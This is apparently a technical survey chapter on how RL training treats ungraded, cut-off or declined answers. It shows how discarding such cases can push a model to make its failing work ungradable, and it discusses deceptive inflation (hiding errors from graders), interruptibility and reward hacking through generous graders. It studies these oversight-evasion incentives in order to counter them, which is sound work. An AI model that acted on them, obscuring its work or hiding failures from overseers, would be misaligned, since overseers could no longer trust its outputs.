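So far the judges and raters have made their choices independently of the model, but in lending the model often determines which labels anyone sees. A bank approves the applicants its model scores highly, sees whether they repay, and retrains the model on the results. Applicants may also change in response to the model, for example by improving their credit scores. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies both effects together.

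Earlier theory assumed that the bank sees every outcome. In that case, repeated retraining converges to a stable model, one that already best fits the population it produces, if applicants respond only weakly to changes in the model and the loss function has the right shape. Valdrighi and colleagues show that this convergence can fail completely when the bank sees outcomes only for approved applicants, even if nobody reacts to the model.

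In the example, 10% of loan applicants have x = 1 and the other 90% have x = −1. All of them would repay. The model has one adjustable number θ, between 0 and a maximum B, and predicts repayment with probability σ(θx). The bank approves anyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%. If the bank could see every outcome, it would set θ to 0, because raising θ improves the predictions for the 10% but worsens them for the 90%. Everyone would then have a predicted chance of exactly 50% and get a loan.

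If the bank starts with any θ above 0, it approves only the 10%. They all repay, and a higher θ always fits their data better, so retraining moves θ to B, as far from the right answer as the model can get. With B = 5, the model gives the other 90% of applicants a 0.7% chance of repaying. Its average loss on the whole population rises from 0.69 to about 4.5. But its loss on the approved applicants is only 0.007, so the model looks almost perfect in the bank's own records.

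The example is deliberately extreme. A model with a second adjustable number could have predicted that everybody repays. But a reward model that filters its own training pairs is in a similar feedback loop.

### Assuming the worst about missing labels

Valdrighi and colleagues don't leave rejected applicants out. They suppose that the bank can place each one's chance of repaying between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, and they train the model against roughly the worst chance in that range. Let Δ be the model's loss if the applicant would repay, minus its loss if the applicant would default. The loss they use for a rejected applicant is

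loss if the applicant would default + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

The expected loss is linear in the chance of repayment, so its maximum is at l or u. The formula is a smooth approximation that is never below that maximum. Approved applicants keep their ordinary loss, since the bank knows whether they repaid.

In the two-group example, suppose the bank knows nothing about the rejected group, so l = 0 and u = 1. The best θ is then log(1/0.9), or about 0.105, instead of 5. The model gives the rejected applicants a 47% chance of repaying, up from 0.7%. That is still below the threshold, so the bank keeps rejecting them and never finds out that they would have repaid. If the bank knew that at least 12% of them would repay, θ would be 0 and everyone would get a loan.

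The researchers bound the distance between this method's next model and the one that full information would have produced. For a model that adds up weighted features, the bound is

distance ≤ (R/γ) × average of (u − l), counting approved applicants as zero

where R is the largest possible size of an applicant's features and γ measures how sharply curved the loss is. If the bank rejects half of its applicants and the range for each is 0.1 wide, the average is 0.05. Repeated retraining can multiply the bound by up to 1/(1 − η), where η is below 1 and grows with the population's sensitivity to the model. If η is 0.5, the long-run distance from the stable model is at most twice the one-step bound. The theorem doesn't show that the method settles down, only that it stays nearby.

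The bank can narrow the ranges by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances of repaying. If the chance changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of difference, and approved applicants repay 60% of the time, a rejected applicant one unit away has a 45% to 75% chance of repaying.

The researchers tested the method in a simulation that started from real credit-score data. In each of 400 rounds, 100,000 applicants sought loans, the bank decided whom to approve, credit scores changed and the bank retrained its model. The bank's objective also penalized scoring Black and white applicants differently. The worst-case method came closest to matching a bank that could see every outcome, and the average range for rejected applicants narrowed to about 0.08. Reusing approved applicants from earlier rounds did almost no better than using only the latest ones. A method that combined weighting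 with predicted outcomes failed, perhaps because weighting relies on each applicant's chance of approval, which is zero for rejected applicants under a fixed threshold.

Unlike real banks, the simulated bank knew how quickly the chance of repayment could change between similar applicants, which can't be estimated from approved applicants alone. Getting this figure wrong by half did little damage, with a final distance from the stable model between 0.16 and 0.28, compared with 0.21 for the correct figure. But the researchers' method for estimating it from data relies on approving a small number of applicants at random. The theory also requires a convex loss with a single lowest point, which neural reward models don't have.

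Similar caution can still help a reward model. Fang and colleagues wanted theirs to estimate both a score for each answer and how much people's opinions of it would vary. Votes on which of two answers is better can't separate score from variation, because doubling all the scores and all the variation leaves every predicted vote unchanged. So they added rough labels that placed each answer in a low, middle or high group. They got better answers when they chose by a pessimistic estimate, which lowered the scores of answers with more variation. However, the rough labels came from other models, so the method needs a grader that can give every answer at least a rough label.

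Caution alone doesn't produce the missing labels. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) describes an earlier result by Kilbertus and colleagues that using a fixed threshold can make every later policy suboptimal. Wei then works out how long a decision maker should keep accepting cases to learn from them. If future rewards count for less than present ones, the decision maker should start out lenient and become stricter, and may eventually stop accepting cases for good. If only the long-run average matters, the best policy always gives every case some chance of being accepted. A developer who expects to use a reward model for years therefore has more reason to keep collecting judgments on difficult cases than one who will soon replace it.

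### Filling the gaps with experts' agreement

De-Arteaga and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that when experts decide a certain kind of case the same way every time, the experts may well be right, and their decision can stand in for the missing outcome. Their 2018 paper applied this to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers choose which reports to investigate. Only an investigated report shows whether the authorities later removed the child from the home.

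The researchers trained one model to predict the call workers' decisions, which are recorded for every report. Where it gave less than a 5% chance of an investigation, they assumed no removal would have followed. They then added these cases to the investigated ones and trained a second model to predict removals.

On the real data this made little difference. Few reports were so clearly unimportant, and a model trained only on investigated reports already extrapolated to them reasonably well, giving them fairly low risks. The researchers also built a version of the data in which call workers correctly dismissed all but the most obvious cases. With that version, the model trained only on investigated reports did badly on the dismissed reports, and adding the experts' decisions largely fixed this. Tests on the investigated reports alone did not reveal the problem, so a reward model's accuracy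 on clear pairs is a poor guide to its accuracy on the pairs raters skipped.

The method depends on the experts being right when they agree. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, acknowledge that agreement may come from shared errors or biases, and that the data alone can't show whether it does. They suggest checking whether the experts' consistent decisions treat demographic groups differently, but a difference would only be a warning sign.

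Apparent agreement among call workers may also reflect one person's habit. If a single worker handles every night-shift call, a model can predict the decisions on those calls very confidently even though no one else has judged them. The 2021 method therefore estimates how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more, and it uses only predictions that don't depend heavily on one or a few workers. On the hotline data, it was better at identifying children whom call workers consistently treated as high risk but a model trained on removals had missed.

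This approach suits courts and hotlines better than language model training. A judge who detains a defendant is often confident that release would be a mistake, so the judge's opinion can stand in for the missing outcome, but an overseer who leaves a proof ungraded has no opinion to copy. The approach could work for answers that raters skip because they are plainly worthless, such as pages of gibberish, which a developer could reasonably count as failures. It could also work if better-qualified reviewers agreed about proofs that ordinary raters can't follow. But if a developer pressed ordinary raters to judge those proofs, they might agree only because they all find confident writing persuasive. Treating their agreement as the truth would then teach the reward model to prefer confident proofs, including wrong ones.

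## Which way discarding pushes the trained model

When an overseer discards a proof because it is too hard to grade, the training algorithm treats it much as if it had earned the average score. Discarding therefore helps a proof that would probably have scored below average and hurts one that would have scored above average. As long as the model can tell its good work from its bad work, this pushes it to keep the good work easy to grade and let the bad work become hard to grade.

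### The score a discarded answer gets

Consider a single problem. Let p be the chance that the overseer can resolve a response, and V the average reward of the responses it resolves. If every unresolved response scores a constant c, the model's average score is

pV + (1 − p)c = c + p(V − c)

An ungradable response earns c instead of the reward it would have received if graded. Being graded therefore benefits the model only when its expected reward from grading is higher than c.

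If the algorithm subtracts a fixed baseline b from each reward, discarding an unresolved response has the same effect as giving it a score of c = b. A graded response with reward r gets a push of r − b, so a response scored b gets a push of zero, the same as a discarded one.

When the baseline is the average of the graded attempts, b equals V. A small change in the policy changes the average score by

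p × (change in V) + (V − c) × (change in p)

and with c = V the second part is zero. This leaves an average update of p∇V, where ∇V is the change to the model's parameters that raises V fastest. Training raises the average among graded cases and is indifferent to how many there are. A policy that gets 80% on 600 graded attempts out of 1,000 does as well by this measure as one that gets 80% on all 1,000.

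This holds even in small groups. The baseline is calculated from the graded attempts, so their pushes add up to zero. Of the seven graded solutions to the algebra problem, three get +0.571 and four get −0.429. All seven are gradable, so being gradable gets no net push. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, dividing by the spread of the scores changes the size of the update but not its direction.

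The factor p slows learning, but it doesn't make the ungradable attempts gradable. A group with fewer than two graded attempts gives no update, which is true of about 81% of groups of eight if the overseer can grade only 10% of attempts.

*DAPO* may differ slightly. Its formula averages scores over the whole group, so the low scores of hidden cut-off answers may stay in the baseline. The baseline would then fall further below V as more attempts go ungraded. This would weaken the push to make poor attempts ungradable, but not necessarily remove it.

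*VeriGraph* (2026), a system for training agents that analyse data, discards an attempt if it runs out of turns before submitting an answer or if none of its tool calls succeed. The stated reason is to stop the policy from imitating its own malformed attempts early in training. This reason holds only if those attempts would have scored above the baseline. Training makes attempts that score below the baseline less likely, and discarding malformed attempts with low scores prevents that.

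### Sound and doubtful attempts

Suppose half of a model's attempts at a problem seem sound, and 90% of these are right. The other half seem doubtful, and 30% of these are right. If the overseer grades every attempt, the model's average score is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60.

Now suppose the model makes its doubtful attempts ungradable four times in five, perhaps by leaving out the steps a reader would need. The overseer can still grade all the sound attempts and a fifth of the doubtful ones, which is 60% of the total. Attempts that are both right and gradable make up 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48 of the total. The model's score depends on what happens to the other 40%:

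- Discarding them gives 0.48/0.60 = 0.80.
- Scoring them 0 gives 0.48.
- Scoring them 0.3 gives 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, the same as before.

The model is right 60% of the time in every case. A score of 0.3 is the break-even point because the doubtful attempts would have earned 0.3 on average.

If the model made every doubtful attempt ungradable, discarding those attempts would give it a score of 0.90. Training would then reward it as much as a model that had learned to make only sound attempts and really was right 90% of the time, because that model would also score 0.90.

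Discarding also weakens the incentive to improve the doubtful attempts. One more percentage point of accuracy on them raises the average among graded attempts by half a point when everything is graded, but by only a sixth of a point when four in five of the doubtful attempts can't be graded.

### What the push depends on

The model must be able to detect, at least roughly, when an attempt is failing and to affect whether the overseer can grade that attempt. It doesn't need any information about the overseer; it only has to write obscurely more often when an attempt is going badly. If it made sound and doubtful attempts ungradable equally often, the average among the graded ones would stay at 0.60.

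If a model has only a weak sense of which attempts are likely to be wrong, discarding gives it only a weak incentive to make those attempts ungradable. For example, if sound attempts were right 65% of the time and doubtful ones 55%, making four in five doubtful attempts ungradable would raise the score only from 0.60 to 0.63.

If each problem has its own baseline, the difference must also be between attempts at the same problem. Suppose a model gets 90% on an easy problem and 30% on a hard one, and can't tell its better attempts at either from its worse ones. With separate baselines of 0.9 and 0.3, the average push on each problem is zero, so the model gains nothing by making its work on the hard one ungradable. With a shared baseline of 0.6, attempts at the hard problem would get an average push of −0.3 if graded and none if discarded, so ungradable attempts would have an advantage.

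A problem that is always voided gives no push, but it can still slow learning if its attempts take up room in the batch. *Selective Rollout* (2026) explains that when the algorithm averages over all attempts and half of them have zero push, the effective update is half as large. *DAPO* avoids this by discarding problems on which the attempts are all right or all wrong and sampling others until the batch is full. In its tests, this step raised the score on a mathematics competition from 42 to 50. The discarded problems were resolved cases that would have given no push anyway, so discarding them doesn't create the incentive described here.

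Even with separate baselines, a model that learned to write vaguely on problems where its attempts vary in quality might do the same on problems where all its attempts are bad.

### Other ways to treat an unresolved attempt

An overseer could make up for a shortage of graded attempts by asking for new ones until it has enough that it can grade. If the baseline is the average of the graded attempts, this pushes the model in the same direction as discarding, but harder, which strengthens the incentive that may have caused the shortage. The push is stronger because every group is full of graded attempts, so the factor p disappears from the update. In the example, the push would be about 1.7 times as large.

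Counting unresolved attempts as passes is worse. The model in the example would score 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88, and it could reach 1.00 by making everything ungradable. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies a reward of this kind for a model that says whether a program is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm the failure. No test can confirm the answer "correct", so a model that gives this answer about a buggy program is rewarded whenever the tests miss the bug.

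*Honesty Is a Race* compares two rewards that had the same average value at the start of training. One was given for a failing input only if a checker confirmed it, and the model's inputs became valid more often. The other was given by lottery, and the model's inputs didn't improve. This fits the formula, because V can rise above c during training if the model gets better at the graded work. The sign of V − c at the start is therefore a poor guide to where training will end.

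Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, tested generous graders in a setting where the true reward could be computed exactly. The policy learned to pad its work. With one grader, the true score fell modestly, from 0.731 to 0.667, while the grader's score ended much higher, at 0.940. The test used only 96 episodes.

Counting unresolved attempts as failures pushes the model to make all its work gradable, which is usually what the developer wants. But it also penalizes good work that is hard to check. Suppose one method of proof is right 90% of the time, but the overseer can follow only half of its proofs, whether or not they are right. Another is right 50% of the time and always easy to follow. Counting unresolved proofs as failures gives the better method an average score of 0.45 and the worse one 0.50. Discarding them gives 0.90 and 0.50, which match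 the methods' actual accuracy here because the unresolved proofs are right as often as the others.

A fixed score between 0 and 1 needs adjusting as the model improves. A score of 0.3 is neutral for attempts that are right 30% of the time, but once they are right 50% of the time, it pushes the model to make them gradable. Discarding, by contrast, implies a score of V, which rises as the model improves. The model's worse attempts are still below average, so it has an incentive to make them ungradable for as long as it can identify them.

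Partial credit can also depend on evidence. In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026), a comparison system gives 0.5 to coding attempts that ran out of budget only if they pass the tests.

The table gives the model's score in the example when four in five doubtful attempts can't be graded. If the overseer could grade everything, the model would score 0.60.

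| Treatment of unresolved attempts | Score | Direction of push |
|---|---|---|
| Discard, with the graded average as baseline | 0.80 | Make below-average attempts ungradable and above-average ones gradable |
| Discard, with a fixed baseline of 0.6 | 0.72 | Make attempts ungradable if they would average below 0.6, and gradable if above |
| Resample until gradable | 0.80 | As for discarding with the graded average, but stronger |
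| Fixed score of 0.3 | 0.60 | Make sound attempts gradable; no push on doubtful ones |
| Count as a failure | 0.48 | Make everything gradable |
| Count as a pass | 0.88 | Make everything ungradable |
| Better review that gives the true verdict | 0.60 | None |
| Void the whole problem, whatever the model writes | none | None |

### A push and a learned aim

Training does not directly make a discarded attempt more or less likely. Discarded attempts become more common only because clearly written failures become rarer and the model has to write something else instead, so the increase doesn't mean that the model wants to escape grading. What it writes instead could be a vague failure or a better attempt. The derivation shows the direction of the pressure, but not which of these is easier for a real model to learn.

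Discarding hard-to-judge cases also rewards the model for keeping its good attempts gradable, so it would lose reward if it tried to avoid the overseer across the board. Counting unresolved cases as passes comes much closer to training the model to do that.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) distinguishes two incentives that an agent can have when a supervisor may override its actions. An agent has an adversarial policy incentive if it gains by changing its own behaviour to avoid being overridden, for instance by looking falsely interpretable to the supervisor. It has an adversarial state incentive if it gains by changing its surroundings, for instance by disabling an off switch. Writing an obscure proof is like the first case, and crashing the grading server is like the second. Both can raise the average score among graded attempts, but a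 model that only writes text has far more chances to stumble on obscure proofs than on ways to crash the server.

Teaching the overseer to read the obscure style could help show whether a model uses it out of habit or to avoid grading. A model with only the habit would keep using the style until training made it rarer, while one that was trying to avoid grading might switch to another style that the overseer couldn't read.

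### Interrupted agents

Researchers found a similar bias when studying how to interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot earns 0. If each trip counts as one job, going outside seems to be worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Counting unresolved cases as failures has the same effect.

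Deleting the interrupted trips would solve the problem in this example, because the rain has nothing to do with how well the robot carries boxes. But a short post, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, shows that deletion can also mislead. If we ignore a discount for delay, action a is worth 1/3 on average and action b is worth 1/2. Some runs that start with action a pass through a state where a human always interrupts, and the rest earn 2/3. If the trainer deletes the interrupted runs, action a seems to be worth 2/3, so the agent chooses it over b. The agent then gets interrupted more often, although nothing rewarded it for being interrupted. This is a small example of the p∇V result, since the agent picks the action with the best average among the runs that remain.

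Orseau and Armstrong propose having the agent learn as though it would never be interrupted again. They prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already does this in the long run. It calculates an action's value as if the best available action will follow, even if a human forces a different one. Another algorithm, Sarsa, learns from the action that actually follows, so it learns to avoid interruptions unless someone modifies it. The proof requires that the agent sometimes go uninterrupted in each situation, at least at first, so that it can find out what would have happened. This requirement is much like the full-support condition for decision markets.

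They leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, which are usually used to train language models, can easily be made safe in this way. Langlois and Everitt's analysis is discouraging. They prove that an agent trained to maximise its total reward has both adversarial incentives, while an agent that learns the way Q-learning does has neither. Scoring whole answers and reinforcing the best ones resembles training the first kind of agent. But these results concern agents whose actions are overridden, whereas an overseer who can't read a proof leaves it unchanged and only fails to give a verdict.

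Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, summarises the approach roughly as updating after an interruption as if the agent had received exactly the reward it expected. For unresolved attempts, this would mean giving each one the score it would have earned on average. A doubtful attempt would get 0.3 and a sound one 0.9, so the model would gain nothing by making either ungradable. Discarding instead gives both the same implied score, and the difference between that score and 0.3 is the incentive to write doubtful attempts obscurely. But somebody would have to estimate the 0.3 without being able to grade the attempts.

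### Graders who guess at what they can't see

Human graders often judge an outcome from the parts they can see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when reinforcement learning uses such judgments. In one example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. The grader sees only a log. If the agent suppresses error messages, a failed attempt leaves the same log as no attempt.

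The rewards are 1 for installing the driver and stopping, 11 for installing CUDA as well, and −4 for a failed attempt. Suppose hiding a failure lowers the reward by another 5, to −9, and the CUDA installation works half the time. An agent that leaves errors visible earns 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 on average, while the true average for an agent that hides them is only 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−9) = 1.

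The grader's belief about a silent log determines which agent scores better. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that the log hides a failure, she values it at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1. This is higher than the −4 for a visible failure, so the agent that hides errors scores 5.0 and the honest one 3.5. If she puts the chance at 60%, she values a silent log at −5, and the agent that hides errors scores 3.0, less than the honest one. The two agents score the same at 50%. Lang and colleagues confirmed thresholds like this one in small simulations.

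A suspicious grader can also push training the wrong way. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the driver and earn 1. The suspicious grader values the resulting silent log at −5, while an attempt with visible errors averages −2.5. Training therefore favours an attempt that will probably fail, because the visible errors show that the agent isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hiding of errors deceptive inflation. Their proof covers cases where what the grader sees is a fixed function of what happened. If training on her judgments then leads to a policy that isn't truly optimal, that policy shows overjustification, deceptive inflation or both, compared with a truly optimal policy that training would not have chosen.

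The theorem assumes a grader that always gives a judgment, so it doesn't cover discarding. But discarding the silent logs in the first example would favour hiding errors even more. The agent that hid its errors would average 11, because all its remaining logs would show a successful installation.

Lang and colleagues also show that a perfectly rational grader who knew the policy exactly would get the average score right even if she saw nothing. In the example with sound and doubtful attempts, she would know that 30% of the ungradable attempts were correct and score them accordingly. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and it is especially unrealistic during training because the policy keeps changing.

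A more practical idea is to have the learning algorithm correct for what the grader can't see. In four simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that used the grader's beliefs found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the grader's judgments in that case were consistent with more than one set of preferences.

### Rewards that exist even when nobody sees them

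Theories of reinforcement learning usually assume that the agent sees a reward for every action. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The environment still gives each action a reward, but a separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. If a household robot spills water while its owner is out, it receives no feedback, but the spill is just as bad. The robot shouldn't learn that all behaviour is equally good when nobody is watching, or that breaking a sensor is a good way to avoid negative feedback.

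The agent's goal is to maximise all rewards, including those it doesn't see. By that standard, the model in the example scores 0.60 no matter how many doubtful attempts it makes ungradable. Training that discards those attempts optimises a different goal, because it counts only the rewards that the monitor shows.

An agent given the right goal still doesn't know what the unseen rewards are. Many algorithms assume that anything untested is valuable, so that the agent will try it and learn. Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling (2024) show in *Beyond Optimism* how this can fail. An agent in a corridor can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but it sees what a coin is worth only if it first presses a button, which carries a penalty. The agent takes the nearer coin without pressing the button, sees no reward and never revises its estimate, so it keeps collecting the small coin.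 The paper's method instead sends the agent to whatever it has tried least, including the button. The paper proves that an agent exploring this way will find the best policy, provided that every reward is sometimes visible and the agent is never shown a false one.

When some rewards can never be seen, no method can guarantee the best policy. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) has the agent assume the worst about those rewards. In the paper's illustration, one path leads to a snake, another to gold bars and a third to something the agent can never observe. The agent takes the gold, even though the third path might lead to a more valuable treasure chest.

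This resembles counting unresolved cases as failures, except that the agent first deliberately tries to observe each reward. Otherwise, early pessimism could stop it from ever learning about rewards that are merely hard to see. An overseer following the same principle would check whether better reviewers could grade a certain kind of proof before counting such proofs as failures.

Both papers prove their results for worlds with a limited number of situations, where the agent can count how often it has seen each reward. A language model rarely writes the same proof twice, so its trainers would have to infer missing rewards from similar proofs. Mohammedalamen warns in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* that agents can carry what they learned from visible rewards too far into cases where rewards are hidden, and proposes that they act cautiously there. A reward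 model has the same problem with ten-page proofs when raters have judged only short ones.

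## Unfinished and declined answers under automatic grading

Where a program does the grading, developers have deliberately varied how they treat two kinds of ungraded answers: those cut off by a length limit and those in which the model responds that it doesn't know. The model can influence how often both occur, since it controls how long it writes and whether it answers. These experiments therefore come closer than most to testing how discarding answers affects a policy.

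### Dropping answers that run too long

Training runs limit the number of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, in each answer. *DAPO*, released in March 2025, gave a right answer 1 and a wrong answer −1. By default, it also gave −1 to an answer cut off at the limit. Its developers argued that penalizing sound reasoning for its length might give the model a misleading signal about whether the reasoning was valid. When they instead left cut-off answers out of the training updates, a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 30% to 36%.

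Chance variation in test scores probably doesn't explain the six-point difference. The competition has only 30 problems, but the developers averaged 32 attempts at each, and *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports a standard deviation of 1.2 points for such an average. Dropping was also the first change they made to the basic recipe, so the difference doesn't include the effects of other changes. A second training run might still have given a different result.

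After one more change, however, the developers added a penalty for long answers that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to a full point at the limit of 20,480, and the model's score rose from 38% to 41%. They had noticed that very long answers often consist of gibberish or repetition. When cut-off answers are dropped, the worst of these avoid any penalty, because text that repeats itself until the limit gets no score. It is unclear whether the final recipe still drops cut-off answers. If it does, a wrong answer that ends at 20,000 tokens scores about −1.9, while one cut off at the limit receives no penalty.

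### Tight and generous limits

Discarding a cut-off answer treats it as if it had earned the average score of the graded ones, so the effect should depend on what the answer would have earned with more room. Suppose 60% of finished answers are right. Under a tight length limit, many cut-off answers are good solutions that needed more space, and perhaps 50% of all cut-off answers would have been right. Discarding them then misestimates that share by 10 percentage points, and marking them wrong misestimates it by 50. Under a generous limit, most cut-off answers are making no progress, and perhaps 5% would have been right. Discarding them is then off by 55 points, and marking them wrong is off by 5.

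The theory also predicts that dropping unfinished answers will make attempts longer when they are unlikely to succeed. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0 and the baseline is 0.6, an attempt with a 10% chance of success gets an average push of −0.5 when the model stops and guesses. If the model carries on to the length limit instead, the attempt is dropped and gets no push.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (NVIDIA, June 2025) gives the most systematic comparison. Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages, limiting answers to about 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and then 32,000 tokens. They ran each stage twice from the same starting model, once dropping cut-off answers and once giving them a negative reward. Dropping was clearly better at 8,000 tokens and slightly better at 16,000. The two were about equal at 24,000, and penalising was better at 32,000.

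About 30% of answers ran over the limit at the start of the 8K stage, and the developers think penalising so many added a lot of noise. The training method counts every token equally, so the penalties on these long answers also carried a lot of weight. With an average answer of a little over 5,000 tokens, the cut-off 30% made up nearly half of the text the model learned from.

All this fits the theory, but so does a simpler explanation. The developers tested every model with room for 32K tokens. At the 8K stage, the limit was only a training device, and an answer that broke it might have done well in the test. At the 32K stage, the training limit and the test limit were the same, so an unfinished answer really was a failure and the penalty graded it correctly. The developers also ran the two final models with twice the room, which helps to separate these explanations:

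| Test | Dropped in training, 32K test | Penalised in training, 32K test | Dropped, 64K test | Penalised, 64K test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

With more room to answer, the gap in mathematics shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.6 on one test and 0.3 on the other, so at least half of that advantage seems to have come from finishing in time. On the newer coding test the gap stays at about three points, so the model that had learned to be brief was better at coding even when brevity no longer mattered. The simpler explanation doesn't predict this. But these are small differences between two training runs. The developers put the standard deviation of a single AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, so a gap of 1.2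 could easily be chance.

### Longer answers and loops

In *Part I* (August 2025), a study of training tricks, Liu, Liu and colleagues reported the same pattern in other models. They trained two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one only pretrained and one also tuned to follow instructions, with answers limited to 8K, 16K or 20K tokens. Dropping cut-off answers helped substantially at 8K and very little at 20K.

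They also found that models trained with dropping wrote longer answers than models trained without it under the 20K limit, as the theory predicts, but shorter answers under the 8K limit. The 8K result is puzzling, because penalizing answers that run over the limit should shorten answers at least as much as dropping them does. Liu and colleagues say that dropping encourages concise answers when the limit is strict, but a dropped answer gets no score, so it can't encourage anything by itself.

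The paper's appendix suggests a better explanation. Weaker models sometimes stated the right answer and then rambled until they reached the limit. The grading program found the right answer in the text and gave it full marks. Ordinary training therefore rewarded some answers that never ended, and dropping cut-off answers removed that reward. Of the five treatments of an unresolved case, the experiment compared discarding the case with a mixture of counting it as a failure and counting it as a pass.

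The same detail may account for their results on repetition. They searched backwards from the end of each cut-off answer for repeated text and calculated the share of these answers that were stuck in a loop. In the instruction-tuned model, this share rose steadily during ordinary training, but it fell and stayed low when cut-off answers were dropped. This suggests that dropping did more than shelter bad answers, since that alone should not have made loops rarer. Liu and colleagues think that the model learned to tell a finished answer from an interrupted one. Ending the accidental reward for rambling would also make loops rarer.

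The measure is also hard to interpret because it is a share of the cut-off answers, not of all answers. Suppose 100 answers in a thousand are cut off and 60 of them are loops, so the share is 60%. If dropping cut-off answers raises their number to 200 and 70 of those are loops, the share falls to 35% even though there are more loops. Answers did grow longer under the 20K limit, so something like this could have happened there.

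Their other observation about loops supports the theory more directly. Under the 20K limit, cut-off answers were often repetitive, while under the 8K limit more of them were reasoning that needed more space. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) similarly found that most answers from trained models that ran past a 32K-token limit also ran past 64K. At generous limits, then, a cut-off answer usually wasn't about to succeed, and the average score is far too high for it.

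### Training only on the shortest answers

Nohara and colleagues also tried to reproduce GFPO, a 2025 method for making answers shorter. It samples a large group of answers to each problem, trains on the shortest and drops the rest. The grader could have marked every answer, so none are unresolved. But GFPO still excludes the long answers because of what the model wrote, so the incentives should be much the same as for output-determined voiding.

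They trained two small models by sampling 16 answers to each problem and keeping only the eight shortest. The models' answers grew longer than those of a comparison model with no length control, especially late in training and on problems outside the training set. The method had seemed to work at first because the logs mistakenly recorded the average length of the eight answers kept instead of all 16.

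Their explanation is that the method discards long wrong answers, which have to be penalised for the model to learn to stop writing them. They did not test this, but the arithmetic supports it. If six of the eight shorter answers are right and two of the eight longer ones are, the group's average score is 0.5. Ordinary training then gives the shorter answers a total push of +2 and the longer ones −2. Discarding the longer answers removes this comparison, which favoured brevity. The average rises to 0.75, and the pushes on the shorter answers add up to zero.

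This explains why the answers didn't get shorter, but not why they grew. The most likely reason is that longer reasoning often helps. In their main experiments, Nohara and colleagues trained models with length penalties of different strengths. As answers grew longer, the answer a model gave most often to a problem was right on more problems, but its individual attempts varied more. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with answers of around 6,600 tokens, but only 19.5% with no length penalty and answers of over 12,000 tokens.

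Longer answers can reflect both better reasoning and wasted text, and average length doesn't show how much of each there is. The same doubt applies to the longer answers under the 20K limit and to the finding in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* that answers grew faster when the researchers dropped more of the overruns.

### A price for "I don't know"

If a program gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, a model that says it doesn't know earns the same as one that guesses wrong, so guessing always pays. Several teams have therefore given declining a score of its own. TruthRL, a training scheme from 2025, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. A model with a chance q of being right expects

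q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

from answering, which is more than 0 only if q is above 50%. If a wrong answer costs λ instead of 1, answering pays when

q > λ/(1 + λ)

A penalty of 3 therefore sets the break-even accuracy at 75%, and a penalty of 9 sets it at 90%. In *Abstention as an Action*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trace this rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on when a classifier should refuse to decide.

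A declined answer gets a fixed score instead of being graded or discarded. Discarding declined answers would have the same effect as giving them the average score of the graded ones. With a baseline shared across questions, a model would then gain by declining every question on which its chance of being right was below its average score. That would raise the average, so the remaining questions it was least sure of would become worth declining too, and so on until it answered only the questions it was surest of. A fixed score doesn't rise with the average.

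### Starting just short of the threshold

*Honesty Is a Race* (November 2026) tested whether the threshold holds in training. One of its experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and grade-school mathematics problems. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so the break-even penalty for a wrong answer was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. Answering earns more reward on average than declining only if the penalty is below that value.

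The results agree with this only roughly. In two runs with a penalty of about 9, the model ended up declining at least 97% of new problems. In a run with a penalty of about 3, it ended up declining at most 40%. (The paper gives payoff ratios, which convert to these penalties.) None of the runs with a penalty below the break-even point collapsed.

The run with a penalty of 3 succeeded even though, at the model's starting accuracy, each answer lost about 0.2 points on average and declining lost none. The paper explains that the model gets better at mathematics as it trains, and once its accuracy passes 75%, answering gains points on average. The race in the paper's title is to reach that accuracy before the model stops answering, because a model that no longer answers gets no more practice. With a penalty of 9, the model needed to reach 90%, and it stopped answering before it got there.

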